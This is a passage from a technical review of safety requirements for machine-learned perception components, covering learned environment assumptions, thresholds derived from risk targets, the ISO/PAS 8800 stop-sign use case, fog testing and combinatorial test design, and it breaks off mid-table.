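3. It asks the model checker to prove that the component meets φ for every input that fits the formula.

The loop ends when the proof succeeds or the time runs out. The output is a condition such as "the sum of these two speeds stays below 0.0011 for one second". An earlier version learned the formula with decision trees, which could compare only one input at a time with a constant. For the drone, a decision tree might give "wind below 6 m/s and gaps wider than 1 m". The 2021 version uses genetic programming, which starts with random formulas and repeatedly recombines the ones that do best. This version could express a wind limit that falls as the gaps get narrower.

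Engineers want an assumption to be sound, meaning that the requirement holds under it, and informative, meaning that it rules out as few inputs as possible. The assumption "the drone stays on the ground" is sound but useless, because it rules out all flight. The two aims conflict in practice because complicated formulas are hard to model-check.

Gaaloul and colleagues saw this conflict in the software that controls the orientation of ESAIL, a small satellite for tracking ships. When the satellite already points the right way, the software must command almost no torque about one axis. The software broke this requirement when they checked it alone, because it received inputs the rest of the satellite would never produce. The engineers' assumption was a formula with ten terms, which the model checker could neither prove nor refute. When EPIcuRus was set to favour informative assumptions, it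 learned formulas close to the engineers' version. When it was set to favour proof, it found a simpler, sound assumption in about six hours. Across 32 combinations of requirements and input shapes, some of them for simpler models from Lockheed Martin, genetic programming found a sound assumption in 31 cases, decision trees in 26 and random search in 22.

How a team may use a learned assumption depends on whether the inputs it excludes can occur. On the satellite, they cannot occur if the engineers are right about the other components, so adding the assumption corrects the specification without reducing safety. Wind above 4.5 m/s does occur, so a similar formula excluding it would be a restriction that somebody has to enforce.

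A team therefore needs to recheck failures before excluding them. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) describes a method that learns readable rules for when a test fails, replacing part of the simulation with a learned approximation that takes less compute. The method produced 56 rules for an autopilot, and a check against domain knowledge confirmed that 47 describe spurious failures, which arise from inputs the system was never meant to handle. The other nine may describe real faults, which a team could hide by turning all 56 rules into operating limits.

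A learned assumption can also fit the tests too closely. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020), which proposes a similar counterexample-based loop, warns that the assumption may apply only to the good test runs.

Trained models make the problem harder. EPIcuRus relies on a model checker for its guarantee, and even the satellite's conventional control software had to be partly rebuilt before the checker could load it. For a network that processes camera images, a team would have to describe the tests with a few variables, such as light level and distance, and would probably have to do without the proof. The learned formula would then only summarise the tests. At 9 m/s, the drone sometimes passes and sometimes fails under the same conditions, so a useful limit would also have to state an acceptable failure rate.

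A more recent method derives the ODD itself from recorded data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, place a bell-shaped function around each recorded condition, with a value of 1 at the centre that falls towards 0 further away. They combine the values at a new condition x as

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …

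If two recordings near a condition x each contribute 0.5, the combined value α(x) is 0.75. The condition lies inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold, set so that only a small, chosen share of genuine operating conditions falls outside. Around conditions known to be outside the ODD, the method shrinks the functions until the combined value is low enough.

This method is useful when experts cannot say in advance how conditions such as weather and speed interact, and Christensen and colleagues tried it on both artificial data and an aviation case. But the resulting ODD covers the conditions in which a system has operated, whether or not it met its requirements there. If a team recorded the drone's flights at 9 m/s as normal operation, 9 m/s would be inside the ODD even though nearly half of the runs failed. The team could label failed conditions as outside, but the method doesn't allow a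 condition to be both inside and outside, so somebody would still have to decide how many failures should put a condition outside.

### Whether a requirement may be weakened to fit the model

A serious objection to relaxing a safety requirement is that the requirement comes from a hazard, which doesn't get smaller when a model performs badly. If developers lower each limit to whatever their model achieves, every model passes and testing no longer protects anyone. Developers may be strongly tempted to do this, because changing a number takes far less work than collecting data for another six months. Small concessions can also add up, since each one looks minor compared with the last.

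*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the requirements' numerical thresholds do not change. A simulated delivery vehicle must reach its goal before running out of energy in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones and rarely hit an obstacle. A verification team, independent of the developers, ran 500 trials with random starting points, in which the vehicle reached the goal 60.8% of the time and spent an average of 15.51 timesteps in unsafe zones. The team also ran 250 trials that started close to the obstacle, in which the success rate fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 timesteps.

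The team could have applied the requirements only to the average over random starting points, where the vehicle had passed. Imrie and colleagues instead advise reconsidering the training and test plans. If later stages still reveal failures, they suggest an override that replaces the model's action with a predefined safe one. With 250 trials, a true success rate of 60% is quite possible, so the first shortfall may be due to chance, which is a reason to run more trials rather than lower the limit.

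The same example contains a relaxation that is easier to miss. The requirement limits the time in unsafe zones on each mission, but the tests compare the limit with an average over all missions. Using the average weakens the requirement, but nobody had to justify the change because it was not a deliberate decision. If the vehicle spent no time in unsafe zones on half of its missions and 31 timesteps on each of the others, the average would be 15.5 and the vehicle would pass, despite breaking the requirement on half of its missions.

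Refusing every relaxation isn't safe either. The shuttle's camera will miss people in dark clothing at dusk even if the requirement stays at 25 m. A requirement that the system regularly breaks gives false assurance, and other engineers may rely on it when they set the top speed. For this reason, van Lamsweerde and Letier deal with over-ideal goals early, while engineers can still redesign the system around the exceptions. The argument justifies admitting that the component falls short, but not accepting the extra risk.

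A relaxation is therefore defensible if the team recalculates the risk for the encompassing system and another measure compensates for the relaxed requirement. The model's developers cannot do this alone, because they don't control the speed, the brakes or the route. In theory, the slower shuttle at dusk meets both conditions. Lowering the detection distance from 25 m to 22 m without any other change is harder to defend. The shuttle would still stop 2 m short of the person, but the original 5 m margin also covered slightly worn brakes and damp roads, and nothing would replace the lost 3 m.

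The team has to base the recalculation on the cases in which the weakened component fails. Suppose the shuttle's designers can accept one undetected person in 10,000 approaches, and the best model misses one in 1,000. They add a radar that misses one person in 20. If the misses are independent, both miss the same person once in 20,000 approaches, which is half the acceptable rate. But heavy rain may affect both. If the radar misses half of the people the model misses, the combined rate is one in 2,000, five times too high. The radar should therefore be required to find at least 90% of the people the model misses, and the team has to test it on those people.

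Narrowing the ODD needs the same check, since it can move a risk out of the analysis without removing it. If the shuttle stops running at dusk, its passengers may walk home along the dark road, where other vehicles can hit them. The town may still prefer that risk to running a shuttle that cannot detect pedestrians in the dark, but it should compare the two risks.

Sometimes a learned system cannot meet a requirement and no other available measure can compensate. For example, the route may be impossible to light, the radar may fail in the same rain as the camera, and a speed low enough to be safe may make the service pointless. The designers then have to keep the requirement and give up the function, at least until a better sensor or model meets it.

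## Setting and revising numerical thresholds

Many changes to a requirement alter only a number, such as the shuttle's 99% recall. An engineer who wants to change the number needs to know how it was calculated, because even a limit given to three decimal places may depend almost entirely on one assumption.

### From a failure rate to a number of frames

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) derives limits for a trained model from a failure rate for the whole car. The example, from the University of York, is a function that keeps a car in the centre of its lane on a US highway. The model finds the lane markings in each camera frame, a tracker then estimates the car's distance from the lane centre, and a controller steers. The car is 1.8 m wide and travels at a constant 31 m/s (about 112 km/h) in a lane 3.7 m wide.

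| Layer | Requirement, shortened |
|---|---|
| System | Keep the car within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. |
| Perception | Do not let the error in the car's sideways position exceed 0.66 m for more than 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. |
| Perception | Do not extrapolate from earlier detections for more than 0.94 seconds. |
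| Learned component | Limit position errors, false detections, missed markings and long runs of frames without a detection. |
| Model | Reach an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall above 0.910, a precision above 0.995 and a mean squared position error below 0.66 m. |

The system target allows one failure in 100 million hours, and perception gets just under half of that allowance. A centred car has 0.95 m of free lane on each side, so an error of 0.66 m leaves 0.29 m.

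The study doesn't state the camera's frame rate. One component requirement limits runs without a detection to fewer than 94 frames, which matches the 0.94 seconds if the camera takes 100 frames per second. At that rate, the 143 frames would last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 m. The car also needs 0.94 seconds to move 0.66 m sideways if it accelerates at 3 m/s², the study's maximum, for half the distance and slows down at the same rate for the rest. The 143 frames have no equally simple source, and Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the full derivations to later work.

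Each component requirement uses a fixed format that gives the context, the condition, the quantity to measure, the limit, the number of inputs, the permitted probability of failure and the confidence. Including the number of inputs avoids the weakness in the shuttle's recall requirement, which counted single images. The requirement on false detections also sets a minimum length of 30 cm, so that the model does not report debris or scraps of worn paint as lane markings. The researchers expect to adjust this length after testing.

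### The assumption behind the accuracy limit

An error in a single frame does little harm, but errors in 143 consecutive frames could take the car out of its lane. Shahbeigi and colleagues set the maximum acceptable probability of such a run at 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If errors in different frames were independent, a model that got 11.1% of frames wrong would produce the run with a probability of 0.111¹⁴³, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁷. Even a model that got 86% of frames wrong would stay below the maximum, so assuming independence does not give a useful accuracy threshold.

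Real errors tend to persist from one frame to the next, as the shuttle's do. To allow for this, the researchers assume that the chance of an error grows by a factor of k = 1.05 with each frame. They don't print the formula, but the following one reproduces their result, with P as the chance of an error in the first frame:

P × 1.05P × 1.05²P × … × 1.05¹⁴²P < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

Solving this gives P < 0.027, so the model must classify at least 97.3% of frames correctly. Small changes in k have a large effect on the answer:

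| Growth factor k | Highest permitted error rate | Lowest permitted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (independent errors) | 86.2% | 0.138 |
| 1.04 | 5.3% | 0.947 |
| 1.05 | 2.7% | 0.973 |
| 1.06 | 1.4% | 0.986 |

The study includes no measurement to support the value of 1.05. The risk target, by contrast, has little effect on the permitted error rate. Making the allowance 360,000 times smaller, to account for all the frames in an hour, would lower that rate only from 2.7% to 2.5%.

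If this is the formula they used, it is also mathematically flawed, because with P at 0.027 the computed probability of an error passes 1 at the 76th frame and reaches about 27 at the last. Capping each factor at 1 would raise the permitted error rate to about 24%. This means that the growth formula describes the persistence of errors poorly, not that a model with a 24% error rate is safe.

A simpler description uses the chance q that a wrong frame follows another wrong frame. The probability of the whole run is then P × q¹⁴². The allowance permits a q of up to 0.883 when 2.7% of frames are wrong and 0.875 when 11.1% are wrong, so quadrupling the error rate barely changes this limit. But if q is 0.95, so that an average run of errors lasts a fifth of a second, even the model with 2.7% errors exceeds the allowance by a factor of about 30,000. A team would do better to measure how long errors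 last on recorded drives and set a limit on that duration.

### The thresholds the study chose

Shahbeigi and colleagues set the final accuracy requirement at 0.889 instead of 0.973, explaining that they balanced the stricter figure against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results". At 100 frames per second, this raises the permitted number of wrong frames from about 9,700 to 40,000 an hour. The tracker can probably bridge many of these errors, but the study doesn't calculate how much the tracker or any other safeguard reduces the risk. Without that calculation, nobody can tell whether the safeguards justify 0.889 or only a stricter figure such as 0.95. Validation results are an even weaker reason to relax the requirement, because using them may mean setting it to match what the model already achieves.

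The accuracy limit of 0.889 has no effect. Recall here is the share of frames with a marking in which the model reports it, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. A model that meets the limits on both gets at least 90.5% of frames right, however common markings are, so it always meets the accuracy limit too. If the study had kept 0.973, accuracy would have been the hardest of the three limits to meet on an ordinary highway. If markings are present in 95% of frames, the recall and precision limits allow errors in about 9% of frames, more than three times the 2.7% that 0.973 would allow.

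The recall and precision limits come from two bounds. One is the 2.7% limit on errors. The other comes from the limit of 94 frames without a detection, which the researchers convert into a rule that at most 79.8% of frames may lack one. This percentage follows if frames are independent, since 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The derivation therefore assumes correlated errors in one step and independent frames in another. The two bounds alone also don't determine recall and precision. The published values fit a road where markings appear in only 22% of frames, which would be unusual for a highway.

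The limit on position error requires a mean squared error below 0.66 m, but squaring an error in metres gives square metres. If the limit means 0.66 m², a detector that places both markings 0.8 m too far left in every frame passes with 0.64 m², even though the car's estimated position is always 0.8 m off. If the researchers meant the square root of the mean squared error to stay below 0.66 m, the limit should be 0.44 m². Even then, a detector that is 2 m off in one frame out of ten and exact in the others passes with 0.4 m², because an average can hide dangerous frames.

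### Failures that restart the process

Accuracy limits do not cover systematic failures, which happen every time a certain input occurs. If the model cannot detect markings on a particular kind of pale concrete, it will fail along the whole length of a road paved with it. Shahbeigi and colleagues therefore require developers to remove such failures. Any reproducible failure in validation invalidates the earlier assumptions, and the team must repeat the safety process.

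The rule is sound, but it needs a definition of "reproducible". A network that is fixed after training gives the same output whenever it receives the same image. Replaying a recording will therefore reproduce every error in it, so a team whose model has a permitted error rate of 11.1% would have to restart the process at once. A workable version would require a restart when errors recur in new recordings under a condition engineers can describe, such as wet concrete with the sun ahead.

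To look for such conditions, the researchers divide the operational design domain (ODD) into partial domains. They begin with one, such as a highway in sunshine, and add others that differ in at least one attribute, such as rain. Each partial domain has its own performance requirements, and together the domains must cover everything in the ODD that affects the model. Engineers can leave out an attribute such as air temperature, but they must record that they did.

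### Tightening a threshold and paying for it

For their hands-off driving function, Abbaspour and colleagues attach a measurable quantity to each requirement, estimate the remaining risk from tests in many scenarios, and compare it with a target such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, they tighten a requirement and test again. For example, the car alerts the driver and slows down when its confidence score falls below a threshold, which they might raise from 0.80 to 0.85. They might also combine the sensor readings more often.

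They give no data on the benefits or drawbacks of the higher threshold, so this example is invented. A test fleet drives 1 million km at 100 km/h, which takes 10,000 hours. On 20 occasions, a car leaves the approved road while its score stays at 0.80 or above. One in ten of these leads to an undesired event, for a total of two events, twice the target. In 12 of the 20 cases, the score fell below 0.85, so the higher threshold would have caught them.

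The score also drops on roads where nothing is wrong. It falls below 0.80 on 500 occasions and below 0.85 on 2,500. Each time, the car slows down unnecessarily. Suppose one in 5,000 of these slowdowns causes a rear-end collision.

| Per million kilometres | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed exits from the approved road | 20 | 8 |
| Undesired events after these exits | 2.0 | 0.8 |
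| False alarms | 500 | 2,500 |
| Collisions caused by false alarms | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total undesired events | 2.1 | 1.3 |

The new threshold meets the target if the team counts only unnoticed exits, but the total is still too high. Drivers now get a false alarm every four hours instead of every 20, so they may stop taking the alerts seriously. If one false alarm in 1,000 caused a collision, the total would rise from 2.5 to 3.3, and the tighter threshold would make the car more dangerous. The team also has to confirm the result on new drives, because it chose 0.85 after looking at the current ones.

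Raising the threshold far enough to catch the eight remaining exits would set off alarms constantly. An independent check of the road, such as comparing the map with the camera, would probably help more.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes the safety process behind BMW's first Level 3 system, gives an example in which engineers do not change the model's thresholds. A car driving itself in a traffic jam meets a vehicle that has stopped halfway between two lanes. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, this scenario causes 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, more than seven times the rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ for human drivers in all traffic-jam situations combined.

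Most of the risk comes from higher speeds. The engineers could make the sensors react faster by filtering their signals less, but that would cause more false braking. They could also lower the top speed, but then drivers could seldom use the system. They notice that vehicles get stuck between lanes when the neighbouring lane is congested, so they limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it. They then adjust this limit in the simulation until the risk is no higher than allowed.

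### Whether a risk target can be divided into error rates

The York derivation assumes that engineers can divide a risk target for a whole vehicle into limits for its parts. The first division, from harm to a vehicle's behaviour, is fairly well established. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, set out the method in ISO 21448:

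acceptable rate of the behaviour = acceptable rate of harm ÷ (P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(severity))

Suppose a town accepts one serious injury per 100 million km from cars that brake for no reason. Another vehicle is close behind in one out of ten cases of false braking, its driver fails to avoid a collision in one of five such cases, and one collision in 20 causes a serious injury. The product of these three probabilities is one in 1,000, which is the chance that a false braking leads to serious injury, so the cars may brake falsely once per 100,000 km.

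Betschinske and colleagues consider the method ready for use but report several objections from Putze and colleagues. The probabilities may depend on one another in ways that a simple chain leaves out. If several hazardous behaviours contribute to the same harm, engineers have to add up their effects. The vehicle may also influence its own exposure. A car that keeps a longer distance gets into different situations from one that follows closely, so engineers cannot simply reuse probabilities from an older model.

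The dispute is mainly about the next step, which derives an acceptable error rate for a trained model from the target for the vehicle's behaviour. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, ISO 21448 recommends this step for Level 3 and above but gives only vague guidance on how to do it, and ISO/PAS 8800 takes the result as given. The problem hardly arises while a driver supervises the car, because the driver can handle most errors. The acceptable rate might then be one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours, which a team can test on the whole vehicle. Without a supervising driver, the acceptable rate is far lower, and most of the burden of meeting it falls on perception.

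A single error rate also leaves out information that affects the risk. If the requirement is to detect an obstacle at 50 m, a detection at 48 m counts as a failure, although the car may still stop in time or hit the obstacle at low speed. Treating every late detection as a miss therefore overstates the risk. The analysis can also understate the risk if it ignores shared causes such as rain, which shortens detection distance and lengthens braking distance, so the two problems tend to occur together.

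The BMW framework divides risk to some extent. In one example, a car meets a partly blocked lane every 50 hours, always crashes if it doesn't react, and kills someone in one crash out of ten. With a limit of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the system can fail to react in at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ of these encounters. The car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light) detect the obstacle. If the sensors fail independently and equally often, each can miss up to about four obstacles in 10,000. But if one encounter in 10,000 involves something that blinds two sensors at once, the system fails at 200 times the allowed rate even if the sensors are otherwise perfect.

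For this reason, the framework treats such budgets as provisional. Engineers measure the size of each error and the conditions that affect it, then simulate the whole vehicle with these errors and their shared causes. The simulated injury rate determines whether the design is acceptable. This is more convincing than comparing each error rate with its own limit, but it takes much more data and depends on engineers having found the important shared causes.

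A partial reply comes from aviation. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives an error rate for a model that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. The safety analysis allows the learned component to miss a sign with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Because an aircraft passes two such signs on an average flight, Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴. The component examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the model finds it in at least six, so it fails if the model misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the chance of a miss in one image and misses are independent, the probability of failure is

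Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the limit at 0.1, which lowers the failure probability to about 5 × 10⁻⁵ and gives a required recall of 0.9. Rounding towards safety in this way needs less justification than York's move from 2.7% to 11.1%. An earlier analysis of the same system used a different formula and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 with five detections out of 12. By Pai's formula, those values would miss a sign about twice as often as the target permits.

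Pai acknowledges that successive images of a sign are not independent. He argues that the independence assumption serves only to define the requirements, and that engineers must test the component against them with real, correlated sequences. This works only if they test the failure rate per sign as well as the miss rate per image. If the model misses every image of one sign in ten and detects the other signs in every image, its miss rate per image is exactly 0.1, but it fails to report 10% of signs, which is 500 times the target. Pai's list includes the limit per sign, but checking it takes far more test data than checking a recall of 0.9.

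The aviation example is also easier than a self-driving car because the model looks for one type of sign, the pilot remains the main safeguard, and the analysis rates a missed warning as minor. Pai leaves out false alarms and says this makes the requirements too optimistic. Even so, the derivation shows that engineers can turn a risk target into a usable limit for training a model. They still need the limit on whole sequences to decide whether the trained model is safe enough.

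## From a changed requirement to new data and new test cases

A new threshold or a narrower operating limit affects a trained model only after developers turn it into data and tests. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by BSI, the British standards body, applies the road-vehicle guidance to a camera component that detects stop signs. The example follows this work from the first safety requirement to the last test.

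### The stop-sign use case

The car's engineers start from the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. They combine this with the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance to derive three requirements for the learned component. The model's developers then add two model requirements and five dataset requirements:

| Layer | No. | Requirement, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Allocated | SR1 | Detect a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 m. |
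| Allocated | SR2 | Where there is no stop sign, report none in more than 99% of frames. |
| Allocated | SR3 | Place each stop sign within 1.2 m of its true position. |
| Model | MLR1 | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. |
| Model | MLR2 | Reach this score across the listed ranges of six environmental features. |
| Dataset | DR1 | Use images representative of the car's own camera. |
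| Dataset | DR2 | Show only signs found on UK roads. |
| Dataset | DR3 | Draw each labelled box around the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. |
| Dataset | DR4 | Include equally many images of each kind of sign. |
| Dataset | DR5 | Include images of every viable combination of the six features. |

The six features are rain and fog (each none, low, medium or high), glare (none, or at an angle of 0, 30 or 60 degrees), ambient light (normal, bright or dark), how much of the sign is hidden (none, 10% or 50%) and damage to the sign (none, minor or severe).

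The developers begin with about 52,000 images from German roads, showing 43 kinds of sign, and compare them with the dataset requirements. They remove images of signs that the UK doesn't use, merge some wildlife warnings into one class because they are rare, and drop surplus images of speed limits. They also find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones. They use simple formulas to produce fog and generative AI to produce rain and glare, and people check a random sample of the AI's images.

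Merging the wildlife warnings violates DR4 as written. If the car reacts to every such warning in the same way, merging them does no harm, but the developers should then reword DR4. In the German images, traffic drives on the right and most signs stand on the right of the road. No dataset requirement covers which side a sign stands on, because DR1 concerns the camera and DR2 concerns the kinds of sign.

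Test results can be misleading if synthetic rain appears in both training and testing. A model trained on one generator's images of rain may do well on more images from the same generator and still fail in a real downpour. Hawkins allows synthetic images in the final tests where real ones are unavailable. If real images of heavy rain are scarce, it makes sense to save them for the tests and train on synthetic ones.

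The developers set aside a fifth of the images and train many candidate models, starting from a network built for a self-driving truck. They keep the models that meet both model requirements on the images set aside, then pick the one with the best balance between missed and false detections. People who took no part in the development assemble the final test images and add extreme conditions and combinations that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

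### What mean average precision can hide

An object detector draws boxes around the objects it finds and gives each box a confidence score. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the labelled box enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. A common minimum IoU is 0.5.

To calculate average precision, developers sort all the boxes by confidence and go down the list. After each box they work out the precision and recall so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision p against recall r:

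AP = ∫ p(r) dr, for r from 0 to 1

Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of this area over all object classes. If stop signs are the only class, mAP equals the area for that class, although some versions also average over several minimum overlaps. MLR1 does not specify a minimum overlap, so two testers who choose different ones could reach different verdicts on the same model.

Hawkins uses mAP because it combines recall, precision and position in one number, and wants the limit to represent an acceptable trade-off between them. But SR1, SR2 and SR3 are separate limits, and a good result on one does not excuse a breach of another. These three invented detectors all pass MLR1 with a minimum overlap of 0.5:

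| Detector | mAP | Requirement it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Finds 92% of stop signs and reports nothing else | 0.92 | SR1, which demands 95% |
| Finds 96% of stop signs, but also reports one in 5% of the frames without a sign, always with lower confidence than for real signs | 0.96 | SR2, if the car acts on the low-confidence reports |
| Finds every stop sign, but draws each box 10% too wide and 10% too high | 1.00 | SR3, if the car judges distance by the size of the box |

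The first detector passes because a score of 0.90 guarantees a recall of only 90%. The second passes because false detections ranked below all the correct ones do not reduce the area. The score covers every confidence threshold, but the car uses only one. The third detector's boxes have an overlap of 1/1.21, or 0.83, so they all count as correct. Yet the car would place a sign 80 m away at 73 m, an error six times the permitted 1.2 m.

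To validate MLR1, Hawkins asks developers to show that an overlap poor enough to fail the score also breaks the position limit. Safety depends on the converse, that every breach of the position limit lowers the score enough to fail. The third detector breaches the limit and still passes. mAP is better suited to comparing candidate models during development. The final tests can then check recall, false detections and position separately, at the confidence threshold the car will use.

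### Whether a haze level of 0.5 covers "high" fog

The haze test uses a method from Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*. It blends every pixel x of an image with a uniform fog colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε) × x + ε × C

At ε = 0.5, each pixel is half original and half fog. Paterson and colleagues describe ε as a proxy for haze density but don't convert it into metres of visibility. The use case doesn't define "high" fog in metres either, so nobody can tell from the documents whether the model passed.

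A standard formula roughly converts visibility to haze level. Meteorologists define visibility V as the distance over which fog reduces a beam of light to 5% of its strength. Over a distance d, the fog lets through a fraction 0.05^(d/V) of the light, so the haze level is about 1 − 0.05^(d/V).

| Visibility | Haze level for a sign 80 m away | Distance at which the haze level reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
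| 1,000 m | 0.21 | 231 m |
| 346 m | 0.50 | 80 m |
| 200 m | 0.70 | 46 m |
| 100 m | 0.91 | 23 m |
| 50 m | 0.99 | 12 m |

By this estimate, the test covers fog with a visibility of about 350 m or more. If "high" means a visibility of 100 m, the test shows that the model can find a sign at 23 m, but SR1 requires 80 m. The use case also has a different target, that the component be at least as good as a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog. Checking this would require results from human drivers on the same images, which the use case does not report.

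The method's search for the limit adds some uncertainty. It tries a haze level of 0.5 first, then 0.75 if the model gets the image right, and keeps halving the interval until it has the limit to within 0.002. It therefore never tests a level below 0.5 on an image that passes at 0.5, and Paterson and colleagues point out that a pass at one level doesn't guarantee a pass at all lower ones. For two small networks, they also used a prover that covers every lower level. It found the same limits as the tests on 30 images, but provers of this kind work only with some models.

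In the same study, one class of speed-limit sign seemed almost unaffected by haze because two of the networks assigned a blank image to that class. A fog test for stop signs therefore also needs foggy images without a stop sign, to check whether the network reports one anyway.

The model in the use case is called "3b". Paterson and colleagues use the same name for a network that classifies seven kinds of speed-limit sign in 32-by-32-pixel images. If the haze result comes from that network, it illustrates the method but is not evidence about stop signs.

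### Deriving the test cases

Hawkins suggests that developers may respond to a finding like this by renegotiating their requirements so that the car operates only up to a certain level of fog. Suppose the engineers agree to this wording: "The component shall meet SR1 to SR3 at a visibility of 350 m or more. If visibility falls below 350 m, it shall report this within one second."

ISO/PAS 8800 refers developers to four established ways of deriving test cases, and each test case must have a pass criterion. *Analysis of the requirement* means going through its wording and testing each duty in it. *Equivalence classes* are groups of inputs that the system should treat alike, so that a few inputs can stand for the group. *Boundary values* lie just on either side of a limit, where mistakes are common. *Error guessing* draws on experience of what has gone wrong before. Here is one test case from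 each:

| Method | Test case | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the requirement | The car drives into a fog bank, and visibility drops from 600 m to 200 m. | The component reports poor visibility within one second of the drop below 350 m. |
| Equivalence classes | Stop signs within 80 m, at visibilities from 350 to 1,000 m | The component detects the sign in at least 95% of frames. |
| Boundary values | The same road at visibilities of 340 m and 360 m | The component reports poor visibility at 340 m only. |
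| Error guessing | A half-hidden stop sign in the dark, at a visibility of 400 m | The component detects the sign in at least 95% of frames. |

Writing the pass criteria often exposes faults in the requirement. If the component's estimate of visibility can be 10% off, it cannot reliably pass both boundary tests. The requirement then needs a band around 350 m in which either answer is acceptable.

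Equivalence classes are less reliable for a trained model than for ordinary software. In hand-written code, a tester can often see that the program handles all visibilities between 350 and 1,000 m the same way, so one test can represent them all. The tester can't assume this of a network, and so needs many images from each class.

*Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering* (Cheng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping the context of a test fixed and varying only the new boundary condition. For the new fog limit, a tester would keep the same road, sign and light and change only the visibility. If the component fails at 360 m and passes at 600 m, the tester knows that fog is responsible. This is an efficient way to test the new limit, but it doesn't show how fog interacts with rain or darkness.

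### How many test cases every combination takes

DR5 requires images of each viable combination of the six features. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, and light, obscuration and damage have three each, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. If a changed requirement adds a feature with four levels, such as snow, the number rises to 6,912.

The original 52,000 images contain on average about 1,200 of each kind of sign. Without added images, the developers could not have had even one stop sign for each combination, and one image gives very little evidence of how often a model fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent cases all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than p, this chance must be at most 5%. For a rate of 5%, this takes at least 59 passing cases, since 0.95⁵⁸ is still 0.051.

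| Highest acceptable failure rate | Cases without a failure, per combination | For 1,728 combinations | For 6,912 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 101,952 | 407,808 |
| 1% | 299 | 516,672 | 2,066,688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,175,360 | 20,701,440 |

Even the loosest limit requires almost twice as many test images of stop signs as the use case has images of all signs, including both training and test images. Ruling out combinations that cannot occur reduces the number needed only a little. If the team decides that glare never coincides with high fog, 1,404 combinations remain, which still require 82,836 test cases.

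The cases also have to be independent, so 59 frames from one drive past one sign amount to little more than a single case.

A rule that allows no failures often rejects good models. A model with a true failure rate of 1% passes 59 cases in a row only 55% of the time, so it would fail the test in about 770 of the 1,728 combinations. The team can allow one failure if it raises the number of cases per combination to 93, and the same model then passes 76% of the time. By chance, a model that fails 5% of the time in every combination would still pass in about 84 of them.

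A team can avoid these numbers by making a weaker claim. Fifty-nine cases drawn at random from real driving are enough to show that the model fails in at most 5% of encounters overall. But a combination that occurs in one encounter out of 1,000 has only a 6% chance of appearing among those cases, so the test would probably miss it even if the model failed in it every time.

### What pairwise testing saves and gives up

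Nobody can list every driving situation, so the first aim in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) is for test cases to cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. One way to choose these test cases is pairwise testing, which includes every pair of values, such as high fog with a half-hidden sign, in at least one test without including every full combination.

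The six features have 183 such pairs. Each test sets all six features, so it covers 15 pairs. At least 16 tests are necessary because rain and fog alone have 16 pairs. A standard design with 25 tests covers all 183. With 59 images for each of the 25 tests, the team needs 1,475 images instead of 101,952. A seventh feature with four levels adds few tests, since 32 are enough for seven features.

The design needs fewer tests because it leaves out most combinations of three or more features. Fog, obscuration and light have 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations, so a design with 25 tests misses at least 11 of them. The partly hidden sign in fog and low light could easily be among those missed, which is why Hawkins has experts add such cases by hand. According to *TestifAI* (2026), which develops a method for testing combined disturbances, this kind of testing is based on the assumption that most failures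 come from interactions between only a few factors.

In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how well the approach works on models that answer questions about images. They disturbed the image in five ways, such as blur, and the question in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths, which gives 400 combinations per question. They ran all 400 for each of 1,500 questions on four models, so they could tell which failures a smaller set of tests would miss.

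For the two newest models, both from the Qwen family, 26–29% of the questions that passed every single disturbance failed under at least one combination. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed, so an average over all tests would have hidden the problem. Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 combined tests per question:

| Choice of 25 tests | Share of vulnerable questions found (Qwen models) |
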